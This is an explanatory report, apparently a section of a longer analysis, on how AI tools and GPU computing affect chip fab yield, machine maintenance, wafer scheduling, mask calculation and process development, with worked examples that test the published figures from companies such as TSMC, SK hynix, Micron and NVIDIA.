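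Finding the cause of a defect means searching many possibilities, because a wafer passes through hundreds of steps and several machines can often perform the same step. Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis*, present a model that estimates the best result still possible after each part of a wafer's route. It uses the differences between these estimates to attribute defects to parts of the route. They demonstrated it with real wafer histories at IBM but did not report a gain in yield.

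AI agents may be able to take over more of the defect investigation. *SemiFA* (2026) presents agents that combine defect images with machine records and write a report. In one example, the dies were damaged at the edges and the saw blade had reached 94% of its scheduled life, so the system recommended a new blade. However, the machine records were synthetic, so the example doesn't show that the system would find causes in a real fab. Samsung describes agents that find the causes of anomalies and recommend what to check, but gives no results.

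The best evidence that such analysis can raise yield comes from a Swiss factory that makes transistor chips for power equipment. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used data on 1,197 batches, with 3,614 parameters recorded from 200 process steps. Only one parameter had a correlation with yield above 0.25, so simple statistics offered little help. The researchers trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict each batch's yield, then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each prediction into the contributions of individual parameters. When they added up these contributions for each step, one ion implantation step and one etching step stood out. At both steps, some machines appeared to do much worse than others.

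The factory's owner, Hitachi ABB, tested this on a new batch of 24 wafers, which it split into four equal groups. All groups went through the same machines except at the two suspect steps. The company reported yields on a scale from 0 for the worst batch in the historical data to 100 for the best:

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield on this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 38 |
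| Recommended | Poor | 51 |
| Poor | Recommended | 86 |
| Recommended | Recommended | 86 |

The factory's experts attributed the differences to particles in the poor implantation machines and to a loading mechanism that scratched wafers in the poor etching machines. Hitachi ABB could use those machines for other steps, where they did no noticeable harm.

The test leaves little doubt that the choice of machine mattered. The paper's main result, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, is less certain because it compares the six wafers from the best group with the historical average. The gain in output would also be much smaller than 21.7%. Senoner and colleagues cite industry yields of 85% to 95%. At a 90% yield, the loss would fall from 10% to 7.8%, so the factory would get about 2.4% more good chips.

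Hitachi ABB then used the method on another product, which had unusually low yield, and reduced the loss by 51.3%. That figure compares February to June 2020 with July and August, so other changes may have contributed. But the company's standard tools had missed both steps that the AI analysis identified, which suggests that AI added something to the older methods.

The approach can only learn from differences between batches. If an oven always runs at the wrong temperature, the data contain no batches made at the right one. Engineers have to find such problems by experiment.

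### What the large chipmakers report

Among the memory makers, SK hynix has published the most specific results. It uses virtual metrology software from its partner Gauss Labs when depositing thin films. SK hynix reported that combining the software's predictions with process control reduced variability by 21.5% on average and improved yield, though it didn't say how much yield improved. According to AECCafe's *Gauss Labs and SK hynix Publish the Latest Results*, SK hynix had applied the software to more than 50 million wafers by early 2024 and put the reduction in variability at 29%.

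Lower variability adds good dies only to the extent that the old process strayed outside its limits. If results follow a bell curve and variability means the standard deviation, a process with limits two standard deviations from the target has 4.6% of its results outside them, and a 29% reduction in variability lowers this to 0.5%. If the limits are three standard deviations away, only 0.27% of results were outside to begin with, so there is almost nothing to gain. SK hynix did not say how close its process was to the limits.

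Techgoondu's *Breaking ground* (2023) lists older results for Micron, from 2016 to 2020, including 22% less product waste and 50% faster resolution of quality problems. The article presents these as company-wide results. But Chavet's Micron slides, *The Role of AI in Manufacturing* (2023), attribute a halved ramp-up time for new products to Singapore and an 18% gain in labour productivity to Taiwan, so the list may combine the best results of different sites. In a more recent talk, listed as SEMICON Taiwan's *AI-Powered Smart Quality Ecosystem*, Micron described software that predicts measurements for every wafer and simulates how a defect could have formed, but the description gives no yield figure.

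TSMC, the most important manufacturer of AI processors, publishes no figures for these tools either. It says its fault detection and process control keep different machines consistent, and credits them with "remarkable results in yield improvement". In its *2024 Annual Report*, the company also claims significant improvements in product quality, production cycle and machine productivity after it extended the systems to its packaging plants.

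The most direct yield figures come from a presentation at the SEMI workshop, which reported that AI-based defect classification recovered 0.3% of die yield, prevented a further 0.5% to 1% of "yield exposure" and cut the search for causes from days to hours. Yield exposure presumably means dies that the fab would have lost if a problem had continued. If so, the 0.5% to 1% is an estimate of losses that didn't happen, and it depends on how soon engineers would have noticed the problem anyway. SEMI's summary doesn't give the fab, the process or the starting yield. At the production rate of June 2026, a 0.3% increase in good dies on TSMC's N3 lines would equal the output of about 525 wafers a month.

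### Why forecasts promise up to 30%

Industry forecasts are far higher. Porsche Consulting's *From Hype to Impact*, a white paper written with SEMI members, cites a prediction that AI will improve yield by up to 30%. Its own summary promises up to 20% for "yield and tool uptime". The paper doesn't state a starting yield for either number, and the effect depends heavily on it:

| Meaning of "30%" | Starting at 50% yield | Starting at 90% yield |
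|---|---|---|
| 30% more good dies | Yield rises to 65% | Impossible |
| 30 percentage points more yield | Yield rises to 80%, with 60% more good dies | Impossible |
| 30% less yield loss | Yield rises to 65%, with 30% more good dies | Yield rises to 93%, with 3% more good dies |

The number of good dies can rise by 30% only when yield is low, as in the first months of a new node or with a very large die. But yields rise in those months even without AI, as engineers learn, so a forecast that credits AI with the whole rise would be far too optimistic.

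The 0.3% and the 30% also describe different things. The workshop figure is a result that a user reported for one kind of tool, while the white paper gives an upper limit for what mature AI systems might achieve, so both could be correct. Some forecasts are about cost rather than yield. McKinsey's older article *Scaling AI in the sector that enables it* estimated that AI would eventually reduce manufacturing costs by up to 17%. A fab could save some of that money without making any more chips.

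### The missing experiment

TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers don't appear to have published a controlled comparison from a leading-edge line. A fab could run one by randomly assigning wafers of the same product to two groups, processing one with the AI tool and the other with the existing control software, and counting the good dies in each. The Swiss factory did something similar with a single batch. The large chipmakers probably run such tests internally, but they treat their yields as trade secrets.

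Without them, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes in a fab over several months. Judging by the Swiss results, a factory with undiscovered problems could plausibly gain a few percent in good dies. A mature TSMC line that has used these tools for years may gain tenths of a percent from each additional tool. Large AI dies on a new process could gain more, since each defect wastes more silicon.

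Better AI also contributes little to most of these tools. Senoner and colleagues computed the contributions of all their parameters on an office laptop in about a second, and Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card. More computing power would do little for such models because they lack measured wafers and examples of rare faults. More capable AI seems more likely to help find the causes of defects, since engineers still have to combine images, machine records and their knowledge of the process, and then decide which experiment to run.

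## How does AI keep machines running and wafers moving?

A fab also loses output when machines break down, and it loses time when wafers wait in queues. AI tools predict failures and speed up repairs. To reduce waiting, they also choose which wafers each machine should process next.

### Predicting a breakdown

The simplest maintenance policy is to run a machine until it fails. This takes little planning, but the failure may come at a bad time and ruin the wafers inside. Replacing parts at fixed intervals prevents many failures, but technicians end up stopping healthy machines and discarding parts that would have lasted longer. Predictive maintenance monitors the machine's condition to try to avoid both kinds of waste.

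*Predictive Maintenance of Pins in the ECD Equipment for Cu Deposition* describes a prototype for a machine that coats wafers with copper. Four pins hold the wafer in place, and technicians replace them on a fixed schedule. In the prototype, a camera photographs the pins about once a day and software looks for signs that one will fail. *Smart manufacturing at Micron* (Combe, 2025) describes how Micron uses microphones near pumps and robot arms to record normal operation for several weeks. Software then raises an alert when a new pitch appears.

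Other models learn from the sensor readings and alarms that a machine already records. Engineers divide this history into overlapping time windows and label each with what happened next. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) describes some models that estimate the remaining useful life, for example 60 hours until failure, and others that estimate the probability of failure within a set period, such as the next 24 hours.

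Jalali, Heistracher and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Time-to-Failure of Plasma Etching Equipment using Machine Learning*, tried both approaches on six months of records from etching machines at the chipmaker Infineon. Their estimates of the remaining time were only slightly better than always guessing the average. Predicting whether a breakdown would come within a set period worked better:

| Warning period | Warnings that were correct | Wafer runs in the period before a breakdown that the model flagged |
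|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 24 hours | 39% | 75% |
| 3 days | 68% | 91% |

For comparison, a simple rule that predicted each breakdown would come after the average number of running hours was correct in 24% of its 24-hour warnings and flagged 37% of the runs. The best 24-hour model used only the machine's own alarms, weighted by how soon a breakdown had typically followed each one. The three-day warnings look the most reliable partly because a breakdown within three days is much more common than one within eight hours. They also give less guidance on when to stop the machine.

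### When to stop the machine

A planner has to weigh missed failures against false alarms. Suppose a breakdown costs 50 hours of production, while a planned stop that prevents it costs 10. Suppose also that the error rates in the table apply to whole warnings (Jalali and colleagues measured them for individual wafer runs). Over a period with 100 impending breakdowns, the result would be:

| | No predictions | 8-hour warnings | 24-hour warnings |
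|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns prevented | 0 | 36 | 75 |
| Breakdowns missed | 100 | 64 | 25 |
| False alarms | 0 | 108 | 117 |
| Hours lost if a planned stop takes 10 hours | 5,000 | 4,640 | 3,170 |
| Hours lost if a planned stop takes 20 hours | 5,000 | 6,080 | 5,090 |

If each stop lasts 10 hours, acting on the 24-hour warnings saves over a third of the lost time, even though most of them are false. The fab would do slightly better to ignore the warnings if each stop lasts 20 hours.

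A warning is worth acting on if the probability of a breakdown is higher than the cost of a planned stop divided by the cost of a breakdown. In the last row, this threshold is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, but only 39% of the 24-hour warnings are correct. Engineers can set the model to issue a warning only when a breakdown is more likely, but it will then miss more breakdowns.

The right warning threshold also depends on the machine. Stopping a machine with spare capacity for a false alarm loses little production, but any planned stop at the bottleneck reduces wafer output. Warnings therefore have to be most accurate at the machines where preventing a breakdown would add the most output.

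### What less downtime is worth

AI can also shorten the stoppage after a breakdown. Technicians have to find the cause, look for damage and check whether the machine still produces good wafers. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* describes systems that run these checks automatically and apply standard rules to decide whether the machine can return to production. McKinsey reports that these systems can reduce downtime by 30% on average, or about 15 hours per failure. It also reports that a group of generative AI tools for the factory floor, including these checks, typically raises equipment throughput by 3% to 5%.

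McKinsey doesn't say how many fabs the figures cover or how it measured the gains. The figures appear to come from selected cases, and McKinsey, which advises companies on such projects, has little reason to publicise the disappointing ones.

The two figures are at least consistent with each other. If 15 hours is 30% of the downtime, an average failure stops a machine for 50 hours. If a machine runs for 450 hours between failures, it is up 90% of the time. Cutting each stoppage from 50 hours to 35 raises that to 92.8% (450 of every 485 hours), so the machine can process 3.1% more wafers.

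The gain is this small because the improvement affects only the 10% of the time when the machine is down. Even eliminating every failure would add only 11%. If planned maintenance accounts for half of the downtime, the gain from faster repairs falls from 3.1% to about 1.5%. The fab produces more only if the machine is a bottleneck.

The gain is larger for machines that break down more often. At 70% uptime, the same 30% reduction would add 10% to output. McKinsey's *The power of digital* reports that some fabs increased the availability of their bottleneck machines by up to 30% by analysing the causes of downtime, using methods it describes as not new. Availability can't exceed 100%, so machines that gained the full 30% must have been available less than 77% of the time before.

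Micron's results suggest that such gains can accumulate slowly at a large chipmaker. Combe reports that the availability of Micron's machines improved by 4%, based on internal data from 2016 to 2025. Micron introduced many other tools in those years, so predictive maintenance may account for only part of the improvement.

Language models could help technicians with the repairs themselves. A technician can describe a problem in ordinary words, and the model finds the relevant pages of the manual and records of similar repairs at the company's other fabs. McKinsey estimates that this can save technicians up to 20% of their time. As with defects, better general-purpose AI would probably help more with diagnosis than with prediction. Jalali and colleagues found that even the breakdown records used for prediction can be wrong. But the time saved increases wafer output only if machines had been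 waiting for a technician.

### Choosing the next wafer

Fabs move wafers in groups called lots, and each lot returns to the same types of machine for layer after layer. A lot near the start of its route may therefore compete with an almost finished lot for the same lithography machine. Twenty waiting lots can go through one machine in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and the order affects when each lot reaches other machines. Some machines also process several lots at once, so it can be better to wait for a full batch than to start immediately.

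*Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld et al., 2025) explains that even much simpler versions of this problem are NP-hard, so finding an exact solution generally takes impractically long as the problem grows. Even a program that finds a good schedule in a few hours is too slow, because breakdowns and delays make the schedule obsolete within minutes. Many fabs therefore use dispatching rules to choose the next lot whenever a machine becomes free. Common rules are to choose the lot that has waited longest, the one with the shortest job, or the one with the least time left before its due date.

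A rule for choosing a machine's next job can work well in one fab and fail in another. In SMT2020, a public simulation model of a fab with over 1,000 machines, running the shortest job first produced 21% fewer finished wafers than first-in-first-out. But in a simulator based on industrial data, the same rule raised throughput by 13.9% over first-in-first-out, according to *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari et al., 2026). The research team includes an engineer from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics.

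Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed rule with a neural network that learns by trial and error, usually in a simulated fab. Whenever a machine becomes free, the network scores the waiting lots and picks one. It receives a reward when the fab processes more wafers or finishes them on time, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Training is difficult because the effect of one choice may appear only after thousands of others. Yeganeh and colleagues therefore reward all the choices in a six-hour period together, according to how much the fab's overall performance changed.

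The best network raised throughput by 20.7% over first-in-first-out. The shortest-job rule, which needs no training, raised it by 13.9%, so the network was only about 6% better than that rule. The tests covered just 90 shifts, so they may have missed problems that build up slowly, such as a growing backlog of lots with long jobs.

The Infineon engineers in Stöckermann's team used a more demanding comparison, simulating a real fab whose experts had tuned separate dispatching rules for different groups of machines. They tested many slightly different neural networks over weeks of simulated production and created new variants of the best ones, rather than rewarding individual choices. This improved throughput by up to 1% and reduced lateness by up to 4%. On the simpler public models, the same method gave single-digit gains in throughput and double-digit reductions in lateness. Large gains in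 scheduling research may therefore be partly due to simple simulations and weak rules for comparison.

### A scheduler in a working factory

One of the few published results from live production comes from Seagate's factory in Northern Ireland, which makes about a quarter of the world's recording heads for hard disk drives. The factory uses lithography machines and masks much as a chip fab does. *Deployment of an Advanced A.I. Scheduler at Photolithography* (Moss, Xenos and O'Donnell, 2022), written by engineers from Seagate and the software company Flexciton, describes a scheduler that had run there around the clock for more than a year.

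The scheduler relies mainly on mathematical programming rather than a trained model. Engineers write the factory's limits as equations and inequalities. For example, two machines can't use the same mask at once. A solver then searches for the schedule that best meets goals such as high throughput and few mask movements. Because the full problem is too large, the software breaks it into smaller ones and uses shortcuts for some decisions. It produces a new schedule every five minutes, assigning wafers and masks to machines.

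One of the factory's four groups of lithography machines processed 9.4% more lots, compared with several months under the previous system. Lots spent 4.3% less time in the queue, and the factory moved masks 5.3% less often. This is encouraging because throughput and waiting time improved together, but demand, the mix of products or the machines could also have changed between the two periods. Moss and colleagues give no results for the other three groups of machines, and two of the paper's three authors work for Flexciton. The 9.4% counts lots processed by one group of machines, so it doesn't mean the factory shipped 9.4% more recording heads. Flexciton (2025) now advertises throughput gains of 6% to 8% for a whole fab, but doesn't describe the comparison behind them.

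Memory makers have also tested reinforcement learning in production. *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Micron that adjusts the weights a dispatching rule uses to score lots. At first, engineers could accept or reject its suggestions for each shift, and later it ran by itself. A graph shows that bottleneck machines processed more wafers than with the engineers' own weights, but the paper gives no average gain. The graph shows zero for shifts in which the system didn't help or made things worse, and in those cases the fab returned to the engineers' settings.

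There is even less evidence for the fabs that matter most to AI chips. NVIDIA says that using its H200 processors for TSMC's scheduling calculations has brought "notable improvements in fab productivity", but it gives no number. Faster processors let a scheduler consider more options before conditions in the fab change, so AI hardware may directly help a fab here, even if no trained model is involved.

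### Why wafers wait

Machines need some spare capacity to keep queues short. Kingman's formula, a standard approximation in queueing theory, gives the average wait at a single machine:

average wait ≈ V × u ÷ (1 − u) × t

Here t is the average processing time and u is the utilisation, the share of the machine's available time that it is busy. V measures variability and equals (a² + s²) ÷ 2, where a is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its average, and s is the same ratio for the processing time. If lots arrive at perfectly regular intervals and all take equally long, V is zero and no lot waits. If arrivals are completely random and processing times vary just as much, V is 1.

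For a machine that takes one hour per lot on average, the waits are:

| Utilisation | Average wait, V = 1 | Average wait, V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 98% | 49 hours | 24.5 hours |

The wait grows so quickly because a machine that is almost always busy has little free time to clear the queue that forms when several lots arrive together or one takes unusually long.

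AI can lower V by spacing out arrivals or preventing breakdowns, and the fab can use the reduction to shorten cycle time or process more lots. Suppose AI halves the variability at a machine with 90% utilisation. If the fab keeps the same workload, the wait falls from 9 hours to 4.5. If it instead sends more lots to the machine until the wait is 9 hours again, utilisation rises to 94.7% and the machine processes 5% more lots. The fab can also take part of each gain, but it can't have both in full.

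A fab that already runs nearly full can't gain much output by reducing variability. At 98% utilisation, halving the variability allows only 1% more output if waiting times stay the same. The fab could instead keep its output the same and halve its waiting times.

Long breakdowns are especially harmful because lots keep arriving while the machine is down. The machine in the McKinsey example runs for 450 hours on average between 50-hour breakdowns. Suppose each lot takes exactly one hour to process and lots arrive at random at an average rate of 0.8 per hour. An extended version of Kingman's formula, which counts breakdowns as part of the processing time, then gives an average wait of about 24 hours. If faster repairs shortened each breakdown to 35 hours, the average wait would fall to about 11 hours, even though the machine's maximum output would rise by only 3.1%.

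As McKinsey explains in *The power of digital*, starting more wafers raises output only until the bottleneck is saturated. After that, extra wafers lengthen the queues, and the congestion can reduce output. Some fabs cut the number of wafers in progress by 25% while their monthly shipments stayed stable, so the average wafer must have spent about a quarter less time in the fab.

N3 wafers are in short supply, so TSMC has good reason to choose output over shorter waits. But fabs can still speed up urgent wafers by marking them as "hot lots", which go to the front of each queue. The first wafers of a new accelerator could then finish early even in a full fab, though other lots would wait longer.

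## How does AI speed up mask making and the development of new processes?

Before a chip goes into production, engineers have to calculate its masks and, for a new node, find settings that work for hundreds of process steps. Faster computers and AI can shorten both jobs and so bring new chips and nodes into production earlier.

### Computing a mask backwards

Software can predict fairly easily what a given mask will print by calculating how light passes through the mask and the optics, and then how the resist reacts. Computational lithography has to solve the opposite problem, finding a mask that prints the pattern engineers want. Engineers can't simply run the calculation in reverse, because the optics lose the finest detail. As a result, many different masks print almost the same pattern, and some patterns have no mask that prints them exactly.

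The software therefore improves the mask step by step. It starts with a mask that looks like the wanted pattern, simulates the print, measures the errors and changes the mask to reduce them. Suppose a line prints 4 nanometres too short. The software lengthens it on the mask, and in the next simulation it is only 1 nanometre too short. But the change has also sent more light towards a neighbouring line, which now prints too wide, so the software has to adjust both again. Mathematically, it looks for the mask M that minimises the total error:

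E(M) = sum over all points of (pattern printed by M − wanted pattern)²

The traditional method, optical proximity correction, cuts the outlines on the mask into short segments and moves each one in or out, keeping all edges horizontal or vertical. Inverse lithography allows any shape, including curves. Curved masks can print more accurately, but the software has far more to adjust. According to the Korean news report *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속* (이, 2026), the newest extreme ultraviolet machines have made curved masks essential, and the time needed to compute these masks has become an obstacle to mass production.

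According to NVIDIA (2024), a typical set of masks takes at least 30 million hours of processor time. Thirty million hours would take 40,000 ordinary computers about a month, counting each computer as one processor.

### Faster processors or machine learning?

According to that 2024 announcement, TSMC and the EDA company Synopsys were putting cuLitho, a software library that runs these calculations on GPUs, into production. In joint tests, it made the calculation 45 times faster for curved masks and nearly 60 times faster for masks with straight edges. These gains came from GPUs and software written for them, which solves the physics in much the same way as before.

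Machine learning then doubled the speed again. A generative model generates a nearly perfect mask, and conventional physics software derives the final one from it, with less to correct. Using physics software for the last step makes sense because a mistake on the mask would reappear on every wafer.

For curved masks, the gains from GPUs and machine learning multiply to a factor of 90, or about six and a half doublings. GPUs account for five and a half of these and machine learning for one. Better AI chips therefore helped make the masks for the next generation of chips, but better AI models contributed much less. Their contribution could grow, as Siemens and others are also developing models that predict the result of inverse lithography.

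### Why the claims range from 20% to 60-fold

In June 2026, NVIDIA said the same library had given TSMC a "20-50% improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time". Cycle time here means how long the mask calculation takes, not how long a wafer spends in the fab. Both announcements compare GPUs with ordinary processors (CPUs), so the type of hardware compared doesn't explain why their figures differ.

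The most likely explanation is that the newer figure holds the total cost of ownership constant, while the older figures measure speed alone. Suppose a GPU system does the work of 45 CPU systems but costs 35 times as much to buy and run as one CPU system. If the fab replaces each CPU system with a GPU system, the calculation runs 45 times faster. But for the same money, the fab gets only 45 ÷ 35 = 1.29 times as much work done, a gain of 29%. The cost ratio is invented, but the example shows how both claims can be true. The CPUs and their software may also have improved between 2024 and 2026, and a test on selected calculations may leave out work that GPUs don't speed up.

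The 2024 announcement also said that 350 GPU systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems, a ratio of 114 to 1, but didn't explain how this relates to the 45-fold and 60-fold gains. In 2025, NVIDIA reported a 20-fold gain for Samsung, covering both mask calculations and process simulation. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Siemens announced that combining cuLitho with Siemens' Calibre software made mask calculations up to 12 times faster. These figures come from different software and different comparisons, so they don't show a trend.

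The 20% to 50% figure is the most useful one for the chip loop because it accounts for the cost of the GPUs. If a calculation takes a month, cutting the time by that much makes the masks ready one to two weeks sooner. This saving comes once per design and doesn't increase the fab's weekly wafer output. It matters more while a process is still in development, since many changes to a process force engineers to recalculate the masks.

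Some fabs may not finish earlier at all. They can spend the gain on curved masks, which take more calculation but may improve yield.

### Simulating materials and process steps

TSMC's chemistry simulations run 50 times faster on average with cuEST, NVIDIA's library for calculating how electrons behave in molecules and materials. Engineers use these simulations to choose promising chemicals before ordering and testing them. As with masks, most of the gain comes from running physics equations on GPUs.

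AI models can avoid much of this calculation by predicting the forces between atoms directly, but they first need training on the results of conventional calculations. NVIDIA's *Tackling GPU Bottlenecks in Plane-Wave DFT with K-Point Batching and Mixed Precision* (2026) estimates that this takes tens to hundreds of millions of quantum calculations, so faster physics software also makes the AI models cheaper to train. In October 2026, NVIDIA (2026) introduced cuPotential, a library that lets AI agents simulate how atoms and molecules interact.

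Chipmakers train similar stand-ins, called surrogate models, for whole process steps. An engineer runs a physics simulator many times with different settings, and a neural network learns to predict its output. NVIDIA's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations* describes how SK hynix does this for etching, with a network that tracks how the surface of the material moves. Such models can produce in milliseconds a result that takes the simulator hours. They also reproduce the simulator's errors, and their predictions can be very inaccurate for settings unlike those in their training data.

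In November 2026, NVIDIA published a far larger number. EconoTimes' *Samsung speeds up chip simulation in collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Samsung cut one simulation of heat and mechanical stress in a chip from about 18 hours to 41 seconds, roughly 1,600 times faster. Samsung changed three things at once: it used AI to predict the material properties, made the simulation grid coarser, and replaced a 32-core CPU with GPUs. If the grid was four times coarser in each of three dimensions, it had 64 times fewer cells. If the simulation time was also proportional to the number of cells, the AI and the GPUs together would account for the remaining factor of about 25.

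On the same day, a Samsung researcher said AI had made semiconductor simulation 1,000 to 4,000 times faster (박, 2026, *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"*). The method divides a chip or package into small regions, uses AI to predict the temperature and deformation of each, and combines the results. This could be useful for AI accelerators, whose large packages can warp. The researcher said the speedup required both the improved algorithm and the GPUs.

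The same November announcement reported that Samsung's quantum chemistry calculations ran up to five times faster from start to finish with cuEST, the library behind TSMC's 50-fold average. The two companies may run different calculations, but steps that weren't accelerated could also explain the gap. If 82% of the original running time is sped up 50-fold and the other 18% stays the same, the whole job runs about five times faster.

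### Searching for a recipe

Simulations can narrow the choice of recipes, but engineers still have to find one that works on a real machine. A plasma etching step has settings such as pressure, electrical power, gas flows and temperature, and these affect each other. Eleven settings with ten possible values each give 100 billion combinations. Engineers typically test about a hundred, because each test costs more than $1,000 for the wafer and the use of the machine and microscope.

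In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines, measured how much algorithms could reduce this cost. They set up a contest on a simulated machine. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide and meet targets for six measurements, including the hole's width at the top and how far its sides bulged. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting all the targets.

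Six process engineers with doctorates took part. The best of them, who had more than seven years of experience, reached the target for $105,000. The junior engineers spent about twice as much as the senior ones to make the same progress. All of them improved quickly at first but then struggled to meet the last targets all at once, because correcting one measurement tended to spoil another.

Their opponents were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching when every test is expensive. The algorithm fits a model to the results so far, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested recipe. The best version chose the recipe with the lowest value of:

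score = predicted distance from the target − κ × uncertainty

The number κ controls how much the algorithm explores. With κ = 1, a recipe with a predicted distance of 12 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 8. It beats a recipe with a predicted distance of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, which scores 9, because lower scores are better. The first recipe has a worse predicted distance but a better chance of being very good.

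Starting from 32 random recipes, the algorithms beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. Kanarik and colleagues let one unsuccessful attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000. The algorithms wasted most of their tests on recipes an engineer would never have tried.

The researchers then gave the algorithms the best engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings, and let them finish alone. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000, about half of what the engineer had needed. Handing over earlier gave the algorithm too little to learn from, while handing over later meant the engineer had already spent money on fine-tuning, which the algorithm did better.

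Much of the engineer's contribution may have been narrowing the range. A random recipe within the narrower range had a 0.27% chance of meeting the targets, 90 times higher than before.

The cost measure also leaves out time. Engineers tested about four recipes per batch, while the algorithms tested one, so testing 40 recipes would take the engineers ten batches and the algorithms 40. A process team in a hurry might prefer the more expensive method. The savings are small by industry standards. If a new node needed 300 such recipes, saving $53,000 on each would come to $16 million, while a leading-edge fab costs more than ten billion dollars. The cheaper method would matter for AI chips mainly if it brought the node into production sooner.

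### What has changed since the contest

The algorithms in the contest had no built-in knowledge of plasma. Kanarik and colleagues expected that adding such knowledge would let the computer take over earlier, and toolmakers now have better ways to add it. Applied Materials, another maker of chip machines, tries out recipes in simulations of the plasma, heat and gas flow in a chamber. GPUs speed up its simulations of the wafer's surface by up to 35 times, so a study that took a week can finish in a day. The company then trains surrogate models on the results, which let engineers change a setting and see the predicted effect almost at once. An algorithm that starts from such a model no longer needs data from 32 random wafers first.

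General AI models may change the division of labour more. The 2023 algorithms used only numbers, not the pictures of the etched holes. A current language model can interpret such pictures and draw on much of the published research on etching, so it could probably take over some of the expert's early choices. It would have less information about the quirks of a particular machine, which toolmakers and fabs keep private.

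Even with more knowledge, engineers still need measurements near the target. Small interactions between settings there determine whether a recipe works, and a general model of etching isn't accurate enough to predict them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* describes this as the "little data problem", in which a model trained on few wafers tends to memorise them and then fails on new ones.

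The contest also doesn't prove that the method would halve the cost in a real fab. A later talk about the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the simulated process as "not precisely predictive", though good enough to compare engineers with algorithms. Real machines drift and real wafers vary, which could make the fine-tuning harder for both engineers and algorithms.

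### Learning yield on virtual wafers

A recipe that works for one step can cause failures many steps later. To find such problems early, engineers build a virtual copy of the process, called a digital twin. Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency* describes Lam's version, which takes as input the chip's design (the shapes on the masks) and the full sequence of process steps. The software simulates each deposition, etch and clean in turn to build a model of the three-dimensional structure.

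Engineers calibrate the virtual copy of the process with measurements from real wafers. They can then vary every step slightly across thousands of virtual wafers and record which combinations cause a short circuit or a broken connection. A machine learning model trained on these results estimates how much each step contributes to these defects.

Suppose three steps affect the gap between two wires, and their independent variations have standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1 nanometres. The gap then has a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 nanometres. Reducing the first step's standard deviation from 3 to 2 would lower this to 2.4, while eliminating the variation in both of the other steps would only lower it to 3. Engineers can use the virtual wafers to decide which step to work on with real test wafers.

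They can also look for settings that avoid several kinds of failure at once. A deeper etch may fix broken connections but cause short circuits elsewhere, and a team that treats one problem at a time may not notice the short circuits until the next wafers come out of the fab. In October 2026, Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* described this approach as a way to find systematic failures in DRAM, the type of memory chip in HBM stacks, with fewer wafer experiments.

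The method works for failures caused by the design and the process. A simulation can't predict where a stray particle will land, so it does little to reduce the random defects that the Poisson formula describes. Systematic failures are more common early in a new process, when yields are lowest, so virtual wafers should help most then.

The clearest estimate of the saving comes from Merck KGaA, a German supplier of chip materials. Laura Matz, its chief science and technology officer, said that algorithms for optimising results on wafers could halve the number of wafers needed. She called this an initial estimate, and Merck would benefit from a favourable one.

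TSMC is exploring FabTwin, a virtual fab meant for planning machine layouts rather than raising yield. NVIDIA says the approach "vastly improves planning efficiency" but gives no figure.

### What still needs real wafers

Matz also said that nobody knows whether a new material works until it has gone through the full process in a fab. It may have the right properties by itself but still react with the next layer or break down in a later heating step. Engineers can test a few steps at a time on "short-loop" wafers, which takes days or weeks. They need wafers that have gone through every step to find out whether transistors and wiring work together.

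This limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a team needs four rounds of full wafers, and each round takes one week of simulation and twelve weeks in the fab, for a total of 52 weeks. If AI cuts each simulation from a week to a day, the team saves 24 days. If better predictions make one of the four rounds unnecessary, it saves 13 weeks.

Halving the number of test wafers may not save any time, because the wafers in a round go through the fab together. But it does save money, and it frees machine time where development shares machines with production. The extra machine time could be useful at TSMC while N3 wafers are scarce.

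Chipmakers usually move a new process from the laboratory to a pilot line, a small production line where they test whether it works on many wafers in a row. They then have to qualify it by showing that the chips are reliable as well as functional. In a common test, chips run at high temperature and voltage for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, to imitate years of use, and faster computers don't shorten this. Later changes to the process can require repeating some of the testing, and large customers often want to approve them, so a fab can't install every improvement as soon as an algorithm finds it.

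Algorithms may help more when a fab copies a qualified process to new machines. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that when a recipe only needs retuning, engineers could hand over to the computer much earlier because they have already done the rough work. TSMC will have a lot of this retuning to do as it expands its N3 capacity, although each machine still has to process test wafers before it can make chips for customers.

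## How good are chip layouts and designs made with AI?

How much computation a chip design gets out of each square millimetre of silicon depends on its designers. Faster mask calculations and quicker process development help a fab print the design, but they don't change this amount. AI may help designers finish a design sooner or produce a better one, which does more computation per watt or per square millimetre.

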